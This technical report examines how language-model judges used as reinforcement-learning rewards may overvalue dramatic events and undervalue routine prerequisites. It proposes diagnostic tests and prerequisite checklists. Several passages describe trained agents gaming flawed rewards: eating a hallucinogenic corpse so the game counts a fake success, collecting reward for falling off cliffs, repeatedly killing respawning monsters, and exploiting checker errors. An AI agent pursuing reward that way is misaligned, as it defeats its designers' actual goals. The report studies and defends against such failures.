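# Correcting language-model rewards that overvalue dramatic or easily described behaviour

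## Why language-model rewards favour dramatic and easily described events

A language-model reward is a training signal for an artificial agent, based on a language model's evaluation of what the agent did. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and in the process it learns a good deal of what people have written about which actions help and which do harm. Designers use these rewards because writing a reward by hand is hard. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that most hand-designed rewards are suboptimal or lead to unintended behaviour.

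Language models learn from text in which people write at length about fights, crashes and victories, but seldom about the routine steps that make success possible. A model trained on this text may therefore reward an agent too much for fighting well and too little for keeping its equipment in order. This report uses "salience skew" to mean this suspected tendency to score dramatic or easily described events above their real worth and routine events below it.

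### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, so the designer's other goals have no effect unless the rewards reflect them.

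The environment reward comes from the task itself, such as a game score or a check that the agent reached the goal. Reward can also come from a judge, which is a language model or vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that evaluates the agent's behaviour. A model score is the number that the judge, or a smaller model trained on its preferences, gives to an event, a state or a whole trajectory (the record of states and actions in an episode). The judge often works from a caption, a short text describing what happened.

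In an invented example, an agent digs ore in a mine and has to carry it through dark tunnels to a depot. Its lamp needs refilling with oil, and there are trolls in the mine. The environment reward is 1 for delivering ore and 0 for anything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives 0.9 for killing a troll, 0.2 for refilling the lamp and 0.8 for a delivery. With no discounting (γ = 1), two policies compare as follows.

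| Policy | Behaviour in one episode | Model return | Environment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Kills five trolls, delivers nothing | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 0 |
| Courier | Refills the lamp three times, delivers once | 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1 |

An agent that trains on the model scores alone will learn to fight, because the fighter's total is more than three times the courier's. The low score for lamp oil explains only part of this gap. Even if the judge gave every refill a full 1.0, the courier would total only 3.8, which is still less than the fighter, because each troll scores highly and there are five of them. The score for a troll would have to drop below 0.28 for the courier to come out ahead.

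In this setting, an event is worth the difference it makes to the environment return. If the courier needs all three refills to finish the trip, skipping any one of them makes the delivery fail, so 0.2 is far too low a value for a refill. Killing a troll is worth something if the troll blocked the way to the ore. No ore arrived in the fighter's episode, so killing five trolls was worth nothing.

### Three ways to get a reward out of a language model

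In the simplest method, direct scoring, the judge receives a description of what the agent did and returns a number, or a yes or no that the designer converts into one. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work of this kind by Kwon and colleagues (2022), whose language model was given complete trajectories, including the game state and action at every step.

Embedding similarity can provide a reward without asking a language model a question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The designer embeds a description of the goal and a caption of what the agent just did, then rewards the agent with the cosine similarity of the two lists u and v. This is u·v / (|u||v|), which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2023)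 had a language model propose the goals and rewarded the agent by this measure. The formula doesn't measure usefulness. If the goal is "deliver ore to the depot", a caption about lamp oil would probably get a low reward even if the agent badly needed light, because the two texts are about different things.

Motif uses pairwise preferences to score events in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game. A language model picks the better of two events, and a smaller model learns to turn these choices into numbers.

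The first is annotation. The researchers collected game screens from an existing agent at several stages of its training. NetHack prints a short message on about 10 to 20% of screens, and they used these messages as captions. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B two messages at a time and prompted it to summarise what it knew about the game, analyse both messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither.

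In the second phase a small network, the reward model, learned to assign each screen a number r that agreed with those choices. It took only the message as input. The training rule treats the probability that the judge prefers event a to event b as

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

and adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded verdicts. Where Llama 2 had chosen neither, training pulls the two numbers together.

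The third phase is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the reward model's score and the environment reward, whose weight can be zero. The researchers did not use Llama 2 in this phase or update the reward model on the new agent's behaviour.

The formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding a constant to every score does not change its predictions. The verdicts alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and the designer must choose whether an uneventful step earns zero or a small positive reward. The size of the difference reflects how consistently the judge prefers one event, which need not match how much better that event is, so a slight but consistent preference produces a large difference in reward. If the judge picks the troll over the lamp in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is about 2.2; at 99% it is about 4.6.

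Motif is also the best evidence that such rewards can be useful. With the environment reward weighted at zero, its agent reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score. It also fought more monsters and lived longer. Llama 2's preferences therefore contained information about how to play well, and any account of salience skew has to be consistent with that result.

### What people leave out when they write

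In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

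Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two pressures on anyone who communicates. One is to be informative without stating what the listener already knows or can work out, a principle they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. The other is to be interesting. From these they derive hypotheses about what people leave out, several of which bear directly on rewards. People omit assured consequences, such as owning a book after paying for it. They hardly ever state some facts, such as that you cannot grab something out of reach. The bias also varies by genre, so what a judge rates as a good day in a mine may depend on whether its training text about mines came from manuals or adventure stories.

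One hypothesis about reporting bias is that the more people value something, the more they report it, even when it is unsurprising. Accounts of a forest fire, for example, mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt but not the chipmunks. This part of reporting bias helps a language-model reward, which is supposed to track value. But people write mostly about the value of outcomes. A language model should therefore score delivering ore well, but the bias doesn't help it score filling a lamp, which matters only for what it makes possible.

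Text also contains routine knowledge, often by implication. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that buying groceries takes money, without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme list such presuppositions among the places where a system could find what writers take for granted. Whether a language model inherits the bias therefore depends on whether it learns more than how often phrases occur.

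### Whether language models inherit the bias

Small models seem to inherit much of this bias. For *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers rated how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. Books are a poor guide to these colours. In the Google Books corpus, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". The colours that GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT assigned to objects correlated more strongly with the skewed text than with the human ratings. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material and size. Models also trained on images did better but still showed the bias, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

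That last finding did not hold for much larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the colour questions. For objects with one typical colour, guessing from phrase counts gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 reached 82.3% and the largest PaLM 80.8%. Without examples, the same PaLM model scored 53.0%, so part of what looks like missing knowledge depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues claim only that very large models overcome some kinds of reporting bias, and they warn against generalising from colour.

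In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that five models, from BERT to MPT, assigned to pairs of nearly identical sentences. The models almost always rated a possible event above an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop above a laptop buying a teacher. They less consistently rated a likely event above an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy above a boy tutoring a nanny. This weakness matters for rewards because everything an agent does in its environment is possible, so a model judging the agent's behaviour has to distinguish among possible events.

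Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one contained a word that fitted the topic and the possible one did not. In one pair, a car was "given a parking ticket by the brake" or by an explorer. No model beat chance on these pairs, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined internal activations instead of sentence probabilities. In models with at least two billion parameters, they found directions that separated probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events at least as well as the probabilities did, and sometimes far better, including on misleading pairs. Models therefore often contain this information even when their word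 probabilities do not show it. Neither team asked a chat model for a verdict in words, which is what a judge gives. For vision-language models, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, report that OpenAI's o1 correctly identified whether an image showed the moment before or after an event 97% of the time, against 83.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for guessing. On captions that state what an object is not, o1 scored 64.7% and GPT-4o scored 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The newest models in that test date from 2024.

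Kamath and colleagues also offer a reason why success with colours may not carry over. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can learn it once and reuse it, but "before a game" and "before an exam" have little visually in common. Prerequisites are more like "before" than like colours, because what has to happen before an ore delivery has almost nothing to do with what has to happen before a wedding. This is an analogy, but it suggests that the colour results overstate how well a model can judge the value of preparation.

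The link from these findings to a skewed reward is still largely an inference. The studies above measure what people write, and how models rate colours, sentences and images. None has a model rate how much an event helped an agent, or trains an agent on such ratings. Klissarov and colleagues did train agents, but they measured how well the agents played and in what style, so their results don't show whether Llama 2's preferences follow the frequency of events in text. A direct test would take events whose effect on success is known, count how often people write about each, have a judge score them, and train an agent on those scores. There is good reason to expect salience skew, but its size for any particular judge and task is unknown until someone measures it, and it could be small for a large recent model.

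### Three causes that look the same in the scores

The judge's training text is one of three reasons a lamp refill can score 0.2. The other two would apply even if the judge had learned from a perfectly balanced record of the world, so a better model will not remove them.

One cause is that only some events come with a caption. In Motif, the reward model receives only the game's message, and at least 80% of NetHack screens have no message. Those screens all get the same score, whatever the agent was doing. Some messages report mundane events, such as the player bumping into a wall, but someone still chose which events would have a message, and an event without one cannot earn a reward of its own. If the game prints "You kill the troll!" but prints nothing when the agent refills its lamp, the refill earns no reward of its own.

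Having people or models caption the silent stretches does not by itself solve this, because reporting bias affects caption writers too. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of images with their texts, convey anything about before and after. GPT-4's captions for another training set had similar gaps. When annotators captioned 100 photographs under the instructions of COCO, a standard image dataset, 2% of the captions contained information about time, compared with 44% when the instructions explicitly requested it. Requests for one kind of information did not bring out the others, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. A captioner describing an agent's work is therefore more likely to report oil levels if the instructions mention them.

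The remaining cause is that the judge sees a single moment without its context. Motif drew the two messages in each comparison from a large pool of recorded play and gave them to Llama 2 without the games around them, so the model could not tell whether the player was near death or in perfect health. A human expert would have had to guess as well. "You refill the lamp" describes a vital action if the oil is nearly gone and a waste of time if the tank is full, but a judge that receives only those words must give both the same score. Repeated events also get the same score each time, so the fifth troll, which has the same caption as the first, gets the same 0.9 unless the designer corrects for repetition. Motif does this by dividing each score by a number that grows with how often its message has already appeared in the episode.

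Complete trajectories like those Kwon and colleagues used would supply the missing history, but the judge would have to process much more text. They would not correct a judge that undervalues lamp oil because of its training. The score is 0.2 in either case, so a builder cannot tell from the score alone whether to change the model, the captions or the question.

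## Testing a reward for the skew before training

Four tests can narrow down the cause of a suspicious score before any agent trains on it. They need only the judge, the reward model if there is one, and recorded episodes with captions, preferably from agents of differing skill. Human-checked samples are expensive and more useful for audits once training has started. The tests below are ordered from least to most laborious.

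### Rank every caption and read both ends

One way to test for the skew is to score every distinct caption in the recordings, sort the captions by score, and read the top and bottom of the list. Klissarov and colleagues did this for Motif. The most preferred message was "The door opens," followed by messages about moving a boulder, descending the stairs and finding a hidden door. Messages about killing a cave spider, a newt and a grid bug came soon after. The least preferred messages included ones about an unknown command, a kick that missed a kitten and a collapse under a heavy load.

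A crude version of salience skew would not predict this list, because opening a door, which is about as routine as NetHack gets, ranked above every kill. Klissarov and colleagues explain this as anticipation, since doors tend to lead to discoveries. Other entries look less sound. The top list includes killing newts and grid bugs, which are among the weakest monsters in the game, and the message "It's a wall." Near the bottom is "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." A weak, hungry character ought to eat, so the judge may have marked down a useful routine step because the same message reported weakness.

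High scores for kills may also come from the prompt, which listed killing monsters as one way to raise the game score. A researcher can check this by ranking the captions again under a prompt without such examples and seeing which ones move. Klissarov and colleagues compared rankings in this way for prompts that asked for gold, descent or combat. They used ranks because different reward models can use different scales. The combat prompt raised the rank of attacking the pet dog, although harming a pet ranked near the bottom under the default prompt.

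The ranking should use the scores that the agent will receive. Motif sets every score below the median to zero, so its agent received no penalty for the events at the bottom of the list. A routine event just below the median received the same zero as a mistyped command, so the captions near the cut-off are as important to check as those at the top and bottom.

It also helps to record how often the starting agent triggers each caption. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that provide rewards for training language models. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, the damage from a wrongly rewarded phrase depended on the extra reward it received multiplied by how often the untrained model already produced it. A false reward for "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while one for opening with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. In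 the mine, over-rewarding trolls is a more urgent problem if the starting agent already meets them in most episodes.

The ranking has to be redone for each new judge. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes the same exercise on ten reward models for chat systems, which ranked single tokens (words or parts of words) as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer.

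Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, and they warn that this may make the reward worse. They give no figure for the preference, and it isn't visible in their two lists. A three-word message leads the top list, and the longest message in either list is a sixteen-word reprimand near the bottom. Detecting a preference that holds only on average requires a regression of reward on message length.

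### Regress the score on length and vividness

For each caption, fit

score = a(g) + b × length + c × vividness + error

where g is a group of captions whose events had the same outcome, and a(g) is that group's average after allowing for wording. The coefficient b is then the extra score per word among events that turned out equally well. Vividness can come from published ratings of how emotionally arousing words are, or from a count of exclamation marks. It should not come from the judge, whose idea of vividness may contain the skew under test.

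Outcomes can come from the game's logs, such as whether ore reached the depot within the next 200 steps. But these outcomes can make a helpful action look harmful. Agents refill lamps mostly when the oil is low, so refills may precede more failures than idle walking does, even though each refill helps. Grouping captions by event type as well as outcome avoids this problem, but it requires several wordings of the same event.

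In the mine, the captions "You kill the troll!" and "You refill the lamp." have four words each, so length cannot explain the gap between their rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. The exclamation mark still could. If every troll caption has one and no lamp caption does, the regression cannot separate the effect of the punctuation from the effect of the troll.

A positive b does not prove skew either. "You find a hidden door and a seam of ore behind it" is longer than "You find a hidden door" because more happened. Game designers may also write more about the events that matter most. Grouping by outcome removes these effects only to the extent that the logs record what each event was worth.

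### Describe one event plainly and vividly

Rewriting a caption changes the wording but not the event. Each event should get a plain and a vivid caption of similar length, so that the comparison does not measure length again. The scores below are invented.

| Event | Plain caption | Vivid caption |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a troll | "The troll dies." 0.6 | "You kill the troll!" 0.9 |
| Refilling the lamp | "You refill the lamp." 0.2 | "Your dying lamp blazes again!" 0.5 |

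Vivid wording adds 0.3 to the judge's score for each event. The original comparison set a vivid troll against a plain lamp, so wording accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 gap. The other 0.4 remains when both captions are plain and when both are vivid. It could come from the judge's training text or the missing context, and this test cannot distinguish between them. The test also cannot show that the 0.4 gap is wrong, because judging that requires knowing that the courier needs the oil.

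Rewriting a caption can also add facts. "Your dying lamp blazes again!" implies that the lamp was nearly out, which is a good reason for a higher score. A third version, "Your lamp was nearly empty. You refill it.", states that fact without the drama. If it also scores about 0.5, the judge was missing context, and making captions plainer would not have helped.

A judge that compares pairs can be given the two versions together, and it should prefer neither. It should see each pair in both orders, because *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) lists sensitivity to position and to prompt phrasing among the documented failings of model judges.

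The judge's instructions need the same test as the captions. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt without changing its meaning much, and performance on the game-score task hardly changed. On a task that rewarded finding a character called the oracle, however, the agent's behaviour changed completely. With the original prompt, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse, which made it mistake another monster for the oracle, and the game counted this as success. With the reworded prompt, it went down the dungeon and looked for the oracle.

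Wording matters more when the agent writes the text that the judge reads. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model trained on scores for its reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers. A NetHack agent cannot embellish its captions, so it can only seek out events with captions that score well.

### Corrupt good examples and see whether the score falls

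One way to test a reward is to take behaviour that deserves a high score, damage it so that it no longer does, and score it again. Huang, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) for rewards based on the similarity between an agent's behaviour and a written instruction. They tested two designs. Pixl2R compares the current video frame with the instruction. ELLM-, a simplified version of the method by Du and colleagues, compares the changes over several frames with the instruction. Both used CLIP, a 2021 model that embeds images and texts in a common space. CLIP was first trained further on expert play.

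The researchers corrupted matching pairs of trajectory and instruction in four ways:

- They played the trajectory backwards.
- They negated the instruction, turning "do" into "do not do".
- They joined two matching pairs and swapped the order of the steps on one side only.
- They joined two pairs and cut a step from one side, so that the agent did half of what the instruction asked or the instruction covered half of what the agent did.

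The corrupted pairs still received high scores, even though the further training had included similar corrupted examples as negatives. Huang and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses in the reward. It gives more weight to shared words than to resulting states, so it treats taking the red pill as similar to taking the blue one. It is also insensitive to whether all the steps happened and in what order.

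These corruptions test whether a reward recognises failure, which is broader than salience skew. Deleting individual steps can test for the skew more specifically. In the mine example, the judge could score an account in which the agent refills the lamp, kills a troll and sets off with the ore. The account would end before the delivery so that the judge could not rely on the outcome. The judge would then score one version without the refill and another without the troll fight. If the score drops by 0.02 without the refill and by 0.3 without the fight, it depends far more on the fight than on the refill. This is informative only if the troll did not block the way, since otherwise the agent had to get past it to deliver the ore.

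A blank or meaningless caption is a useful control. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and stock phrases such as "Thought process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. All three models date from 2024.

A reward that passes has shown only that it catches these particular corruptions. A trained agent will find others.

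### What happened when agents trained on these rewards

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; Minigrid, a grid world where the agent must touch objects in order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. All the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and received the environment reward. Some also received a vision-language reward, a bonus called DEIR for reaching unfamiliar situations, or both. The scores combine success rates across subtasks and are comparable only within a column.

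| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid, adding the Pixl2R reward model halved plain PPO's score and cut the DEIR agent's from 55.5 to 17.3. Maps of where the agents earned reward suggest why. The Minigrid agents often received rewards before they reached the goal, though the reward model also missed many real successes. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, the agent also collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

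High accuracy on recorded examples did not guarantee a useful reward. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards that the models gave on test examples were correct, yet the agents did worse than plain PPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to situations missing from the expert recordings. Crafter is weak evidence for this, because they also found that their fixed list of instructions limited the agents. The list did not cover zombie attacks, for example.

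To separate the two kinds of error, they built artificial versions of Pixl2R from the true game state. One missed x% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at x% of the map's locations. The false rewards did more harm, but the same x can mean very different amounts of error in the two versions. For example, on a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 each, an x of 20 would remove 2 points of deserved reward in the first version and add 20 points of undeserved reward in the second.

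A second experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, is closer to the problem of skipped preparation. With only a novelty bonus, every agent reached the exit. When the researchers added a reward that credited later instructions even when the agent had not completed earlier ones, the success rate fell to 16.7%. The agents kept returning to the door at the end of the route without the key that opens it. Correct rewards given in the right order kept success at 100% and sped up learning slightly.

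### Why a missed routine step can still be costly

Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that false positives are worse than false negatives, where the agent earns a reward but doesn't receive it. They assume a sparse environment reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They treat the model score as a heuristic h(s) that estimates V*(s), the best return the agent could still obtain from state s. A false positive makes the agent look closer to the goal than it is, so h(s) is too high.

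They borrow a bound from Cheng and colleagues (2021) on how far such a heuristic can distort learning. It has two parts, leaving out discounting and a constant. The first adds up V*(s) − h(s), the underestimates, along the path of the best policy. The second adds up the amount by which h(s) exceeds the best value obtainable under the modified rewards, along the path the agent takes. The second part cannot be positive if h is pessimistic, which means that in every state

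h(s) ≤ the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected h(next state)].

A single overestimate can break this condition. The agent may then move toward the overrated states and encounter more of them, which compounds the error. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives raise the bound and false negatives don't change it.

This conclusion holds only partly when the missed event is a necessary routine step. Such a step lies on the best policy's path, where the first part of the bound counts underestimates in full. A low estimate can also break the pessimism condition, and so remove the protection it offers, even when there are no false positives. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has ore but little oil. The true value of that state is 0.9, and h estimates it at 0.8. Refilling leads to a state worth 1, but h estimates that state at 0 because the judge ignores refills. If every other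 action also leads to a state with an estimate of 0, the right-hand side of the condition is 0, which is less than 0.8, so the condition fails.

The same theory also predicts how much a missing subgoal slows learning. Huang and colleagues model early learning as a random walk, in which search time grows with the square of the distance to the next reward. Four equal stretches of length d take time proportional to 4d². Removing one intermediate reward merges two stretches and raises the total to (2d)² + 2d² = 6d², which is 50% longer.

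In the mining example, correcting the troll score alone is enough to give the right policy the higher return. If trolls and refills both earn 0, the courier's model return is 0.8 and the fighter's is 0. But the agent still has to discover the courier's policy. If it has a one in ten chance of refilling at each of the three necessary moments, it completes one trip in a thousand, and it gets no reward for the refills along the way. A builder should probably fix the excessive reward for drama first, but leaving maintenance unrewarded can still make the right policy hard to learn.

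Later results from language-model training point the same way, with a smaller difference between the two errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes a code-writing experiment from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), with random errors that left the same overall amount of signal in the reward. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that learners lose signal when checkers reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which fixing such rejections raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

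Plesner and colleagues are more cautious. Their coding models stayed within about one percentage point of the clean result when up to 20% of reward groups were flipped, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. They also tried unequal rates of the two errors and concluded that their design could not establish which is worse in general. Their noise was random and fresh each time, so it does not represent a checker's persistent errors, such as a judge undervaluing lamp oil, which more episodes will not average away.

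### Errors that recordings cannot reveal

All four tests use previously recorded or invented behaviour, but training changes what the agent does. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They infer that tests on fixed samples may understate the errors a policy will exploit, and add that nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

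The recordings from the mine might contain ten trolls, each killed once. If trolls come back to life after a while, a trained agent could learn to stand over one and kill it repeatedly, which no caption in the original ranking would have shown. It is therefore best to write the test results as predictions, such as that troll kills per episode will rise while deliveries stay flat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) follows this order for code. Before training, it finds the tasks where wrong programs pass the tests, and then it checks against training what those errors reward. The check matters because not every false positive does harm. In one study of leaky unit tests that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20.

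## Having the judge list the steps a description leaves out

A judge that gives "You refill the lamp." a score of 0.2 may still answer correctly when asked whether a miner needs light. With a prerequisite list, the judge writes out the conditions that the result depends on before it scores anything, and each condition becomes an item that the agent can pass or fail. A dull step then counts toward the score even if no caption makes it sound important.

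### How a list becomes a reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the goal in one sentence.
2. Ask the judge what must be true for the goal to succeed.
3. Turn each item into a check on the game's state or log.
4. Run the checks and combine the results into a score.
5. Only then ask the judge for an overall judgement, with the results in front of it.

For the fourth step, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

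r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the agent passes item j and 0 if it fails, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Suppose the judge lists five conditions for delivering ore, and the builder writes a check for each.

| Item | Check |
|---|---|
| Pick carried | The agent enters the tunnels with a pick |
| Lamp filled | The oil never runs out |
| Ore mined | The agent's ore count rises |
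| Way back open | Once the agent has ore, a clear path leads to the depot |
| Ore delivered | The depot receives ore |

The fighter carries a pick, but it lets the lamp go out and never mines. With equal weights, it scores 1/5 = 0.2 and the courier scores 5/5 = 1.0. Under the judge's event scores, the fighter had earned 4.5 and the courier 1.4.

Two changes reverse that order. The list contains no item for trolls, so killing one earns nothing unless it blocked the way. Each item also counts only once per episode, so repetition earns nothing. The once-only limit would help even with a poor list, so any improvement may come partly from it and not just from the judge's knowledge of prerequisites.

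The best evidence that lists improve a reward comes from training language models to answer questions. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test that doctors wrote, after training with plain ratings from the judge, and 32.0% when the judge was also given a list of criteria for each question during training.

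*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how a list can help. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B score two Spanish translations of a greeting, one correct and one that broke down into fragments of several languages. Without a list, it gave both 100 out of 100. With a list of questions about whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it scored them 95.2 and 0. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often a list makes such a difference. Neither team trained an agent to act in a game or measured salience skew.

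### Whether models notice what nobody states

The same model writes the list and assigns the scores, so it may leave lamp oil off the list for the same reason that it gives lamp oil a low score. Asking directly for the missing steps could still help if it leads the model to state routine facts that the training text only implies.

A riddle posted on the social network Mastodon is a small test of this. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car must be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the riddle tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this mistake "salience bias", because the models focus on the stated distance and overlook the unstated requirement.

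*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on three scenarios of this kind. Six of them preferred walking under all six phrasings of the car-wash question and got only 9 of 108 prompts right overall, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. The researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The need for the car lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount at every distance. So the models took the requirement into account, but weighed it against the distance when it should have settled the question. A judge that treats lamp oil this way would subtract a little for an empty lamp and still give a high score to an exciting episode.

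These researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer, so the models could not reason first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the riddle right in 100 of 100 trials with a short prompt that made it reason in a fixed structure, and it identified the hidden requirement every time. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts from a commercial product, it got 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 right. This result covers one model and one riddle, but it is a good reason to ask for the prerequisites in a short, separate request, since adding "also consider any prerequisites" to a long scoring prompt may have very little effect.

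Wider tests suggest that the explicit question helps, though by less than the riddle implies. *AURA* (2026) used 100 questions whose literal wording hides what the person needs, such as asking where someone is to find out whether they are available. An agent that answered literally covered 0.223 of the hidden needs, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary agent that could reason and look things up covered 0.733, and adding an explicit step to infer the need raised this to 0.804. The benefit of that step seems to depend on worked examples in the prompt. In a further comparison, the gain was 0.163 with examples unrelated to the test and 0.035 without any examples, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

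Noticing a requirement is also easier than acting on it over a whole task. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in 205 simulated situations where the user's request left out something important that the model could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

### How much the lists leave out

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, measured how well a model writes prerequisite lists for Minecraft, a building game in which players need simpler items to make more advanced ones. They asked Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, for the recipe and tools behind each of 391 items. It named the right ingredients for 66% of them and also gave the right quantities for 55%. For the 37 tool-related items, the figures were 81% and 69%. One of the two worked examples in the prompt was a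 diamond pickaxe, which may have helped with tools. Codex made the kind of mistake that matters here when it listed glass as something the player can pick up without crafting or tools.

A newer, smaller audit found larger gaps. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, had Qwen-2.5 14B write plans for 20 tasks in MiniGrid and compared them with their own hand-written subgoals. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subgoals. The plans averaged 8.0 steps, compared with about 3.6 hand-written subgoals per task, and an average of 5.30 steps matched none of those subgoals.

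The matching rule makes these figures hard to interpret. A step counted as a match if it contained at least half of the main words in the hand-written subgoal, and coverage also required the right order. A correct step worded differently would therefore count as both a missing step and an extra one. Many of the extras were small movements, such as "Turn left to face the wall" where the hand-written plan had the agent go to the key. The prompt also asked for a plan of up to twelve steps, which is not quite the same as a list of conditions. The audit shows that a builder needs to review such output before using it, but not that Qwen could not identify the other 45.2%.

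If the judge in the mine example leaves "lamp filled" off its list, the fighter and the courier still get very different scores, so a builder who checks only those two would not notice the omission. It causes problems when scoring two other policies that an agent might pass through while it learns. The dark miner digs up ore but never refills its lamp, and is stranded on the way back. The slow miner refills its lamp whenever it needs to, but runs out of time before it reaches the depot.

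| Policy | Items passed on the full list | Full list | Without "lamp filled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Pick | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Dark miner | Pick, ore, way back | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Slow miner | Pick, lamp, ore, way back | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Courier | All | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |

The slow miner has learned the habit that a delivery depends on and only needs to work faster. The shorter list gives the slow miner and the dark miner the same score, so training does not favour either. The agent has to make enough refills by chance, as it did when refills earned nothing.

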